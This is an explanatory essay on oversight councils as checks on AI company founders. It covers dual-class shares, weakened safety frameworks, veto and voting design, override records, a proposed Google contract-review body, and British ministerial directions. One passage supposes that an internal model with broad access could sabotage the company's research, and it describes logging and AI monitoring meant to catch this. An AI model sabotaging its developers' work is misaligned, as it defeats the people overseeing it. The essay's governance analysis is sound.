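# Oversight councils as a check on the founders of AI projects

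## Why would an AI project need a council to check its founder?

An oversight council is a standing body, separate from the person who runs an organisation, with a defined right to review, delay, block or publicly dispute some of that person's decisions. AI companies have set up such bodies since the late 2010s under names such as ethics board, advisory council and trust. Most have only been able to give advice. A few have more power. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors.

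Interest in these councils comes from the control that founders have over many AI projects. A founder here means the person or small group who began the project and still has the final say over it, whatever their title. The founder decides when to release a model, whom to sell it to and when to stop training a more powerful one, and these decisions can affect people who have no connection with the company. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect directors, who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But a founder who controls the shareholders' vote can choose those directors.

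### How founders keep control

The best-known way for a founder to keep control is the supervoting share, which carries more votes than its economic stake. Elon Musk controlled more than 82% of the votes at SpaceX, which builds AI as well as rockets, going into its June 2026 stock-market listing, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Such arrangements have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, using data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter, that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Across all industries, 41% of newly public companies did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

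Votes matter mainly because they choose the directors, and a founder can also reserve the right to appoint directors directly. Under the terms Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its listing, a single share held by its seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to elect every director the trust does not pick.

An open-source project may have no shares or directors. Control lies with whoever runs the code repository and the download site, and whoever holds the signing key, the secret code that marks a release as genuine so that users' computers accept it. Anyone unhappy with the founder can copy the code and start a rival version, but the name, the users and the update channel stay with the original project. In October 2024 Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of the publishing software WordPress, used his control of the WordPress.org site to take over the listing of a popular plugin from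 the company that maintained it.

Some founders are also hard to replace. Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman of SpaceX, so a board that removed him would have three posts to fill. The formal power to dismiss such a founder may be of little use, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

### The commitment problem

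Founders who want the trust of staff, customers or governments make promises about safety and use. Suppose a founder promises not to release any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise is easy to keep as long as the models pass. But if a model fails while a competitor is about to launch, the founder has more reason than anyone to drop the promise, and also has the authority to drop it. Staff and customers can foresee this and will trust the promise less from the start. Even a sincere founder has no way to prove their sincerity, and may come to believe under pressure that circumstances have changed. The usual remedy is to require someone else's consent to withdraw the promise.

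Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling catastrophic risk, for example, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A substantially rewritten version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem: the level of risk depends on what every leading developer does, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pause pledges, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit.

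Anthropic's argument may well be right. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment that lapses when rivals press ahead gives little assurance in a race. No founder cancelled the promise alone, since Anthropic's directors approve the policy and the company consults the trust on changes to it. But the company could still revoke the promise after consulting the trust.

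Companies have also weakened their safety policies more quietly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares successive versions of two companies' policies. Between February and August 2025, Musk's company xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would review its plans for responding to dangerous capabilities, but later replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification, whereas Anthropic published its reasoning at length. Without such reasons, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has learned something or is backing out of its commitments. A council with access to the internal evidence could judge this better than outsiders.

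### The case for leaving founders in charge

One argument for founder control is speed. A single person can decide in an afternoon, while a council needs notice, a quorum and a majority. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that a board with too high a quorum or voting threshold may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which biases it towards inaction. It adds that a board that cannot call its own urgent meetings will be useless in an emergency. Speed can serve safety as well as sales, because a founder acting alone can withdraw a model the same night it is found to be dangerous.

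The other argument for founder control is that it can protect a project's purpose from its investors. Training advanced models is extremely expensive, and the people who supply the money may care more about profit than about the project's stated purpose. Schuett and colleagues call the gradual shift away from safety and ethics as new investors arrive "mission drift". A founder who controls the votes can refuse them. Founder control does not seem to have cost shareholders much either. Ritter also tracked technology companies' shares for three years after listing, going back to 1980. Companies with more than one share class outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control caused the higher returns, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes,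 and share returns do not measure safety.

Protecting a founder from investors also protects the founder from everyone else, which is the problem with the investor argument. This protection guards the mission only as long as the founder believes in it, and if the founder drifts, nobody else has the power to object. Handing control back to shareholders would bring back the pressure for profit. A council with no money at stake and a say over only a few decisions could check the founder without that pressure, provided it can act quickly enough when necessary.

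### How much checking companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues give the most detailed count of existing checks. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, and they assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers. A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The evaluation first appeared in December 2025, and they have since revised it. The team adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

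The scores are based only on the companies' written frameworks, so a company scores badly if its strong safeguards are unpublished and well if it writes firm commitments, even if it breaks them. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, the Emirati company G42, write its framework.

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On board-level oversight, Stelling and colleagues count three companies whose boards of directors oversee risk through a committee, but their own scores support only two. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% because the board or its committee can make or reverse the final decision. Anthropic scored 25%. Its directors approve the policy and receive the risk reports, but it has no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less. A separate criterion covered oversight bodies outside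 the board of directors, the closest thing in the evaluation to an oversight council. Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the remaining ten companies scored 0%.

The frameworks also leave wide discretion to executives. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's framework, make what the company calls the "ultimate determination". Both chief executives are founders, so giving executives this discretion means giving it to founders.

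Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute used a different method for its July 2026 index, in which seven experts graded nine companies. Five of the nine have safety frameworks, and all five are among the twelve companies SaferAI assessed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had updated their frameworks in April 2026, but little had changed. OpenAI's board committee could still reverse a decision. Google DeepMind named no board-level risk committee, Meta did not specify what power its directors have over the release of a model, and xAI identified no oversight body. Anthropic now briefs its trust regularly on risk, though the institute found it unclear whether the trustees can veto decisions outside one narrow class that needs their approval. The index does not cover the other seven companies SaferAI assessed, including Naver.

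### What a council can be given the power to do

A council's weakest power is to advise. The founder must hear the advice but can ignore it. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own staff, recommends safeguards, which the leadership may accept or reject.

If a council may publish its disagreement, other people can learn of it and respond. Schuett and colleagues write that a board going public can lead to an outcry, resignations from the board, threats by employees to leave, and pressure from shareholders. The harm depends on the company, and they point out that employees have more leverage where talent is scarce.

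A power to delay goes further, because having to wait puts the founder at a disadvantage in a competitive market. The delay also gives directors, staff or regulators time to examine the decision before it takes effect. A veto stops the decision altogether, but even a veto has legal limits. When a company signs a contract that makes an outside council's rulings binding, the worst legal consequence of defying a ruling is liability for breach of contract, and a rich company might choose to pay. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers in practice, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

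A council's strongest power is to appoint and remove the people in charge, because a founder who could lose the job has reason to listen. But this power is slow and blunt. Trustees who elect directors once a year cannot stop a release planned for tomorrow, so a council with this power may still need the power to delay or veto decisions.

### Design questions and three devices

Schuett and colleagues made an early systematic attempt to set out the choices involved in designing an ethics board. Their five questions concern ethics boards in general but apply directly to a council meant to check a founder.

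| Question | Main options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What responsibilities should it have? | Advise directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret ethics principles, hear whistleblowers | Release decisions are among the best points at which to intervene |
| What should its legal structure be? | A separate legal entity under contract, or a team or committee inside the company | Senior management can disband an internal board at will |
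| Who should sit on it? | Rules on appointment, removal, size, expertise, working hours and pay | A company that picks successors can steer the board over time |
| How should it decide? | Majority, quorum, frequency of meetings, binding or non-binding decisions | Binding decisions make the board more effective, and companies less willing to create it |
| What resources does it need? | Money, information, outside expertise | A company can use funding as leverage and can withhold or slant information |

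The paper lists options and offers reasoned guesses about their effects, which its authors did not test. They doubt that any one design suits every company, and they think a board's value depends mostly on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its purpose. They also leave open who should oversee a powerful board. Three devices make these general choices a stronger check on a founder.

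The first is the protected category, a class of decisions that the founder may not take without following a set procedure, such as notifying the council in advance or getting its consent. The founder keeps control of all other decisions, which partly answers the objection about speed. Anthropic's current policy includes such a category. If the company decides to go ahead largely because its own models add little to the risk that competitors already pose, both the directors and the trust must approve the risk report. But someone must judge whether that argument played a "major role" in the decision, and a founder who makes that judgement alone could avoid the procedure by always finding that it did not.

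An override record suits a council that can be overruled. It is a written account of each decision to go ahead despite the council's adverse finding, made for a stated audience such as staff, shareholders or the public. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Requiring a record would be milder, because the leadership would keep that power but have to disclose each use of it. Schuett and colleagues suggest a further condition, that a company's directors could override a council only by a majority as large as the council's own.

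A council has mixed membership when different parties, such as employees, investors and outside experts, choose its members, or when different AI systems fill some of its seats. This is meant to prevent capture, in which a council comes to serve the person it was meant to check, and correlated errors, which members tend to make together. Schuett and colleagues expect people of varied backgrounds to be more likely to notice unprecedented risks. Ten members who owe their seats to the founder may judge little better than one of them would alone, and ten copies of the same AI model have a similar weakness.

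## Which decisions should need the council's consent?

A rule requiring the council's consent works only if people other than the founder can tell when it applies. If the rule covers "dangerous releases", the founder may disagree that a particular release is dangerous. If it instead covers giving outsiders access to any model that scores above a set mark on a particular test, staff and council members can check whether it applies.

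An American research ethics board must approve a study on human subjects before it begins. Export-control authorities publish lists of sensitive technologies, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item abroad. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto over military uses of AI research, modelled on both systems. Predefined thresholds would trigger the veto, which would apply to specific decisions such as a transfer or deployment and leave inquiry and publication free. The case for the veto rests on these precedents. The paper's mathematical model assumes that a veto always takes full effect, so the model cannot show that vetoes work.

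### Six candidates for protection

| Decision | Event that would trigger review | How a founder might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model past a stated risk threshold | A test score above the limit, or the model's first use outside the team that built it | Postpone the test, or never declare the threshold crossed |
| Weakening safety rules | Any edit to the rules, or the removal of a required safeguard | Keep the text and reinterpret it |
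| Changing the principles a model is trained on | Any edit to the document that states them, or training data that conflicts with it | Keep the document and change the data |
| Giving someone secret or unlogged access | An account, or a copy of the model, that the logs do not cover | Share an account that already has access |
| Selling the project | A preliminary agreement to transfer shares, models or signing keys | License the models and let the buyer hire the staff |
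| Altering the council | Any change to its charter, seats, budget or access to information | Leave seats empty |

Risk thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, a phrase that is open to interpretation. Its threshold for automated research is more exact. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation had probably doubled the pace of AI progress. But Anthropic itself decides whether either threshold has been crossed. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the company's reasons for rewriting its earlier policy was that crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause,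 which gave it an incentive not to declare one crossed. A council could avoid this problem by reviewing every model above a certain size, whatever the company's own tests found.

If the council's consent were required only for public release, it would also come too late for some risks. A company may use a model for its own research for months before selling it, and a model with extensive access to that research could sabotage it. Anthropic's risk reports therefore cover some internal models, including any that carry out large-scale, fully autonomous research.

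Changes to safety rules are easier to spot. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each recent version of its policy, and any marked change could trigger a review. But a founder can also weaken a rule by no longer applying it. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, generally in its next risk report. Those reports appear every three to six months, so a council would need to hear about departures sooner.

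Training principles have a similar weakness. Anthropic trains its models on a public constitution, a document describing how they should behave. Anyone can see when the text changes, but the training data is not public. Once the company reaches its automated-research threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that conflicts with the constitution. A council with access to the results would not have to rely on the founder to report a change.

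The same logs could reveal secret access, but a founder may be able to create an account they do not cover. One way to detect such an account would be to compare the computing power the company pays for with the amount recorded in its logs. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers at this threshold restrict the ability of every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on internal use. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

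The council needs to see a sale agreement before it binds the company. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could advise on mergers, fundraising and partnerships, including those with the military. A council with a veto would have to choose which of these decisions need its consent, because a growing company often raises money and signs partnerships.

Changes to the council itself should require its consent, because a founder who could replace its members could appoint people who would approve every other decision. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for how the member decided a case.

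### Vague categories, narrow ones and emergencies

Vague categories lead to disputes about who has authority. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, for example, the independent board was responsible for the social mission and the parent company for operations, and they fought over decisions that involved both. Such disputes usually favour whoever interprets the rule. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the company's scaling policy means.

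One clause in Anthropic's policy handles this better. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the directors and the trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, even if the others disagree. The company alone decides whether the model is highly capable, but the trust can request an outside review either way. A council could similarly let any two members declare that a decision falls into a protected category. The founder would then have to wait, perhaps for a week, while the full council decided whether it did. The wait should be short because two members could abuse this power to delay ordinary business.

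Narrow categories cause fewer disputes but are easier to avoid. If consent is needed to sell more than half the shares, a founder can sell 49% and give the buyer a seat on the board. A charter can also require consent for any arrangement with the same practical effect. This makes the rule somewhat vaguer, but only for unusual deals.

An emergency exception can undo a carefully written rule. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help defend against it. According to GovAI, the second version was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A competitor could meet that condition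 in the normal course of business. GovAI concludes that all of the policy's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding.

A charter can let the founder take cautious steps, such as withdrawing a model or cutting off a customer, without the council's consent. An emergency exception to the consent requirement is then necessary only where safety requires loosening a rule, for instance to let defenders use a restricted model during a cyberattack. That permission could lapse after a few days unless the council confirms it. A founder could still declare one emergency after another, so a second declaration on the same grounds should need the council's consent first.

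### Seven seats and five votes

Even a well-drafted category may give little protection if the voting rule is careless. Suppose a council has seven members, the founder picks three of them, and a protected decision needs five votes. If the founder's three picks vote together for a decision, it still needs votes from two of the four independent members. Any three members can block it by voting no, because only four votes are left.

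If two of the independent seats are vacant, five members remain. If the charter requires five votes, the founder needs both remaining independents, so either can block the decision. If the charter requires "two-thirds of those present", four votes are enough and the founder needs only one independent. Both rules require five votes when all seven members attend, since two-thirds of seven rounds up to five, so the people drafting the charter could easily miss the difference.

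| Vacant independent seats | Independents the founder needs if five votes are required | Independents the founder needs if two-thirds of those present are required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| One | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Two | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Three | Decision cannot pass | 0 of 1 |

Absent members have the same effect as vacant seats. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) uses the example of the European Parliament, which can propose certain amendments only with a majority of all its members. If a quarter of the members are away, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of those present, and if half are away, it needs everyone's. The problem was serious enough that the Parliament's leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays and made attendance a top priority.

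A fixed number of votes is therefore safer against a founder who wants to change something, but it also helps a founder who wants everything to stay the same. If adding a safety rule also takes five votes, the four independents on a full council need only one of the founder's members to join them. If two of the independent seats are vacant, the remaining two independents need all three of the founder's members.

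A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, may not solve this. In the example, a quorum of five would be met even with two independents missing. Requiring at least three independents to be present would work better, although independents could then block a decision by staying away. It also helps to set a deadline for filling vacancies, after which the founder loses any say over who fills them.

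### Loosening and tightening

Loosening a safety rule could require more votes than tightening one. In the example, the thresholds could be five votes to loosen a rule and four to tighten it. The four independents could then add a restriction without the founder's members, while the founder would still need two independents to remove a restriction.

An argument against requiring a large majority of the council to tighten restrictions comes from a proposal for AI chips that would enforce rules agreed between rival states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that if every state must approve a new restriction, the state most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules can be. Similarly, if the council needs a large majority to tighten restrictions, the members least worried about risk set the limit.

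An overly strict rule is also easier to correct than an overly lax one. A strict rule may delay a product and lose the company money, but the council can relax it later. Under a lax rule, the company could publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, and nobody could recall the copies. This argument is weaker for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as how many users may try a new feature, and those may not need the council's consent. It also assumes that delay is fairly harmless, which conflicts with Anthropic's argument about competitors.

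Unequal thresholds also require someone to decide whether a change loosens or tightens a safeguard. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite did both, dropping the promise to pause but adding regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The researchers at GovAI reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive after studying it closely. A council could vote on each part separately, requiring five votes to drop the promise and four to add the reports. But the additions were meant to make up for what the company dropped, and founders would have less reason to offer such a trade if they risked taking on the new duties without being released from the old one. A simpler rule would require five votes for the whole package if any part of it loosens a safeguard.

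Unequal thresholds can also create a ratchet. Suppose the four independents pass a restriction by four votes to three, and a year later one of them decides it was a mistake. Four members now want to repeal it, but repeal takes five. Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite ratchet, under which rules for chips could only become more permissive. Owners would then have no reason to fear abusive new rules, but Aarne and Petrie think this ratchet would often be unreasonable, because new evidence may justify new restrictions. It may also show that an old restriction is useless.

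### The price of a veto

A more general objection is that any veto protects bad rules as well as good ones. In Tsebelis's theory, a veto player is a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Each added veto player makes change harder, or at least no easier, because one more party must prefer the proposal to the existing rule. Change also becomes harder as the veto players' views move further apart.

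In the theory, this stability is neither good nor bad. Tsebelis (2002) illustrates this in *Veto Players* with government budgets. Countries with many veto players tend to keep whatever budgets they already have, so Italy continues to run high deficits and Switzerland low ones. He also finds that countries with few veto players pass significant laws on working time and conditions more often. Nobody has run a similar comparison on AI companies, but the logic applies to any body whose consent is necessary. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a study of political institutions, most scholars take for granted that more veto players make a government better able to commit to a policy but less able to adapt it.

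How well a council works depends heavily on the rules in force when it starts. If the founder writes loose safety rules and then requires five votes for any change, the founder's three members can block any attempt to tighten them. The council will look powerful, but its veto will mainly protect the founder's first draft. Good rules can also become outdated. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a council had needed months to approve each one, the company would have been working under rules it no longer believed in. GovAI prefers an honest change to a promise the company would not keep. That is a good reason to allow changes, but it does not justify letting the founder make them alone.

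A veto player whose views lie between those of existing veto players has no effect on the outcome. Tsebelis calls this absorption. If a company's directors and investors must already approve a sale, a council with views between theirs would never block a sale that both accepted. To add a check, the council needs members who care about something the existing parties do not.

Second, whoever makes the proposal has an advantage. Tsebelis shows that a party making a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick the version it likes best among those the other party will accept. A founder who drafts every proposal can therefore offer the weakest safeguards that the council would still prefer to the present ones. The council could get stronger safeguards if it had the right to propose amendments or attach conditions to its consent.

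### Notice, expiry and deadlock

A council cannot use its veto if it hears about a decision too late. Anthropic's directors and trust usually see a risk report only after the executives have approved it. The company publishes changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, so the public is not guaranteed any warning. Meta's Oversight Board must give its members at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and, except in an imminent emergency, two days' notice of a remote one, according to Schuett and colleagues. Eight weeks' notice would delay most model releases, but two days is hardly enough time to read a long risk report.

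The notice period should start when the council has all the documents, because otherwise a founder could hold back the important ones until the last day. It should also allow time for outside advice. When Anthropic commissions an outside review, the reviewers have 30 days to comment, and they may receive the report up to a week after the directors and the trust do. The trust might therefore have to vote before seeing their comments. Anthropic hopes to have these reviews finished first in future. The charter must state what happens if the period ends without a vote. Counting silence as consent would let a founder benefit from an overworked council, while counting it as refusal would let members block a decision without giving a reason.

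Expiry dates make a veto less rigid. The council's consent to a release should lapse when the model changes substantially, because the members approved a different system. Safety rules can also expire, which forces the council to reconsider them. But if renewal takes five votes, the founder's three members can end any rule by refusing to renew it when it expires.

Aarne and Petrie deal with the same problem in their scheme for chips. Every approving state must sign each new set of rules, which lasts perhaps three months, and the chips lock down if the rules expire. A single state could then threaten to let everyone's chips stop working unless it got what it wanted. To prevent this, they would let a majority extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. In the seven-seat council, four votes could extend a rule and five could loosen it, so the independents could keep a safeguard in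 force but would have to vote for it again from time to time. This also weakens the ratchet, because a restriction that has lost its majority would lapse.

When a council deadlocks, some default has to apply, and whoever prefers that default has little reason to compromise. For a new release, the natural default is that the company keeps offering its existing models and holds back the new one. For a rule that has expired without a majority to extend it, Aarne and Petrie describe falling back to a restrictive baseline that still permits ordinary uses. Building this baseline into chips would be technically hard, but a company could write one into a charter. It might let the company run and repair its current products while barring it from training anything more powerful. Refusing to agree would then neither shut the company down nor leave the founder unrestricted.

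Sahoo and colleagues pair their veto with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. An outside arbitrator is well suited to hear appeals about whether a decision falls into a protected category, because they can compare the facts with the category's definition. Appeals about whether a model is safe enough are riskier, because the arbitrator would replace the council's judgement on the matter it was set up to decide. The decision should stay on hold during either kind of appeal, since a founder who could release the model in the meantime would have nothing to lose by appealing. The founder should have no part in choosing the arbitrator. A court may have to settle whether the arbitrator's ruling binds the company.

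## What does publishing the founder's overrides achieve?

Many founders will refuse to give a council a veto. They may be more willing to publish a record of their overrides, because they keep the final say, but anyone who reads the record may hold each override against them.

### What an override costs

A simple model predicts when a founder will override the council:

benefit of going ahead > direct cost + (chance of a reaction × damage it would do)

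Publishing an override causes delay and adds the work of writing an explanation. The reaction could be resignations, a lost customer, a lawsuit or a new law.

Suppose the council objects to a contract that would earn the company $50 million, and overriding the objection would cost $2 million in delay and legal work. If only the founder and the council see the record of the override, the main danger is that it surfaces later in a lawsuit. If the staff see it, some leading researchers might leave. If the public sees it, customers and politicians could react too. The figures are invented.

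| Who sees the record | Direct cost | Chance of a reaction | Damage | Expected cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder and council only | $2 million | 2% | $100 million | $4 million |
| Staff | $2 million | 20% | $100 million | $22 million |
| Public | $2 million | 40% | $200 million | $82 million |

The founder overrides the council if the record is private or goes only to staff, but gives way if it is public. If the contract were worth $10 million, a record shared only with staff would be enough to make the founder give way. If it were worth $100 million, even a public record would not be enough, so the record is a weaker check the more the founder has to gain.

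How much publication deters a founder also depends on how unpopular the decision is, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Staff might resign over a harmless military contract but ignore a shortcut in safety testing that few of them understand. Fear of a reaction could also stop a founder from overruling the council when its finding is wrong.

A founder can reduce the backlash to an override without changing the decision. One way is to publish the record only once a year, so that staff learn of a contract, for example, after the company has signed it, when they have less hope of stopping it. Another is to publish only the number of overrides, since few people resign over a number alone. Each override may also attract less attention if overrides are frequent.

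The model assumes that the founder's mind is made up, but a founder who has to write down a reason for others to read may notice that it is a poor one. Council members may also take more care over a finding that others will see. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure.

### A review body for Google's government contracts

In March 2026 Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, drafted a 25-page plan for an override record. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and he wanted Google to have a counteroffer ready. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he wrote the plan in his own time and consulted experts in military and surveillance law. He later published a generic version for other companies. The plan gives the power to override to executives because Google's founders no longer run the company from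 day to day, but the same arrangement could apply to a founder.

The plan sets two standards for contracts with armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. A human must have appropriate control over each decision to use force, and the company's AI must not turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff judges whether each contract meets the standards. At least four members come from AI research or development, two from teams that work on defence or public-sector contracts, and one from another field, such as law or ethics. The two from the contract teams do not review their own teams' contracts.

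If a contract might breach a standard, the body reviews it before the company signs. The body has ten business days from receiving the complete documents and can extend this by ten more. If it has issued neither a finding nor an extension by the deadline, the contract may go ahead. If it finds the contract non-compliant, it tells the Chief Scientist, who has two business days to override the finding or pass the decision to the chief executive. Nobody else in the company may override the finding.

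An executive who overrides a finding must write an explanation that answers that specific finding. The draft is inconsistent about the deadline. One passage requires the explanation before the contract is signed, while another allows the executive 30 days to provide it. Requiring it before signing is the stronger rule, because an executive who has already signed has little reason to reconsider. After reading the explanation, the oversight body votes on whether to maintain its finding.

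All AI staff receive an annual report with the number of overrides, the rank of the executive who made them and whether the body still disagreed. It also gives the number of contracts reviewed and the number of findings of each type.

Staff on a project can ask at any time whether it complies, without waiting for the report, and the body must answer within ten business days. If an executive has overridden a finding, the staff learn which standard the project breaches and who authorised it, and the company can no longer require them to work on the project. An override could therefore leave a project short of staff even if nobody resigns.

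The body can also take a dispute to a committee of the company's board, with six of the seven votes for a finding about profiling or five for one about the use of force. The committee may ask for a briefing but does not have to act. Turner expected to give up this provision in negotiations.

| Audience | What it learns about an override |
|---|---|
| Review body | The finding, the executive's explanation and the body's reply |
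| Board committee | The same documents, if enough members vote to send them |
| Staff on the project | The standard breached and the rank of the executive responsible |
| All AI staff | Yearly totals |
| Public | Nothing |

The leadership can change or dissolve the body, but must first give all AI staff 30 days' written notice with reasons. If it announces a dissolution while findings of non-compliance are unresolved, the notice must disclose them. Staff would ordinarily see only totals, so closing the body during a dispute would reveal more than keeping it open.

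The same notice applies to less obvious ways of weakening the body:

- reorganising the company so that relevant AI work falls outside the body's remit
- cutting its budget below the initial level, adjusted for inflation
- leaving a vacancy unfilled for more than 30 days
- reassigning more than one member with a security clearance within a year without prompt replacement
- restricting its access to information
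- any pattern of action that has the practical effect of impairing its work

Turner based these rules on experience. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the prohibition. He wanted to make sure nobody could weaken the review body as quietly.

The body's only binding power is that the company needs its approval to remove or alter the systems that monitor how customers use the AI and can cut off their access. Without those systems, the company might not know whether a customer was breaching the standards, and the body would have nothing to make a finding about.

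### Weak points in the proposal

The Chief Scientist appoints all seven members and can override them. They can also remove a member early with a written explanation that only the other members see. If enough removals impair the body's work, a majority of members can alert all AI staff, but by then the Chief Scientist may have appointed that majority. Turner made the Chief Scientist the one person everyone would have to trust because he hoped Jeff Dean, who then held the post, would champion the plan.

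The draft does deal well with empty seats. While the body has fewer than four members, the company cannot sign any contract that needs advance review, so an executive who left most of the seats vacant would hold up the company's own sales.

The body's binding power is weaker than it looks, because the leadership could dissolve the body with 30 days' notice and then switch off the monitoring. The leadership would have to explain itself to staff, but nobody could block the decision.

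Referring a finding about profiling to the board takes six votes, which may be impossible to get when referral is most needed. Only five votes remain if both members from the contract teams vote against referral, or if both sit out because the contract is their own team's. Taken literally, the rule would block referral when both sit out, even if everyone entitled to vote supported it. Requiring a share of those entitled to vote would fix this.

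The reasons for an override stay secret. One of the company's lawyers attends every meeting, so that the company can treat the findings, explanations and replies as privileged legal communications and keep them from anyone who sues. This secrecy makes the plan easier for a company to accept, but it also makes an override much less damaging to the founder, because most staff cannot tell whether "two overrides" refers to technicalities or to an autonomous weapon. A court might also reject the claim of privilege, since a lawyer's presence does not by itself make a discussion legal advice.

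If a company keeps the record from the public, customers, legislators and voters cannot see it. A number shown to thousands of employees might still leak. Turner marked a staff petition he organised in early 2026 as "not public", and *The New York Times* reported on it anyway. But a company could dismiss a leaked number without explaining it, which would be harder with a document it had published itself.

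Google never tried the plan. Turner suggested over lunch that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who expected an answer to take months, and he never received an evaluation. In late April Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, and Turner resigned, as the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) also records. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner objected that the contract did not bind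 the Pentagon to these limits. Dean has since left Google too, though he has not publicly linked his departure to the deal.

These events also help show how much an executive has to fear from staff. In 2018 Google dropped a military contract after employees protested. In 2026 more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified AI work, and the company went ahead. Turner had guessed that Google would not mind losing a hundred ordinary engineers but would mind losing about ten who were hard to replace. If he was right, a staff-only record works only when a few hard-to-replace people are willing to leave. The protests did have some effect outside the company, as *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it might back out again.

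Hassabis's more basic doubt is that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came ...". He prefers to have influence through a seat at the table. Turner replies that an executive at the table faces the same pressure with less transparency, and also owns shares in the company. An override record takes less courage from a council than a veto does, because members only have to write an honest finding and let someone else decide, though the record will be empty if they are afraid to do even that.

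### Written directions to British officials

British ministers work under a public version of this rule. The most senior official in each government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The officer must object if a minister's plan breaks spending rules, falls below proper standards of conduct, offers poor value or is not feasible. To go ahead anyway, the minister must give the officer a written order, called a ministerial direction. Responsibility for the decision then passes to the minister.

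The government has published directions by default since 2011, according to *Ministerial Directions*, its official collection. The Treasury and the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, also receive copies. If a direction has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, according to a Treasury minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers*. A council could similarly show decisions that involve military or security secrets to a few trusted outsiders.

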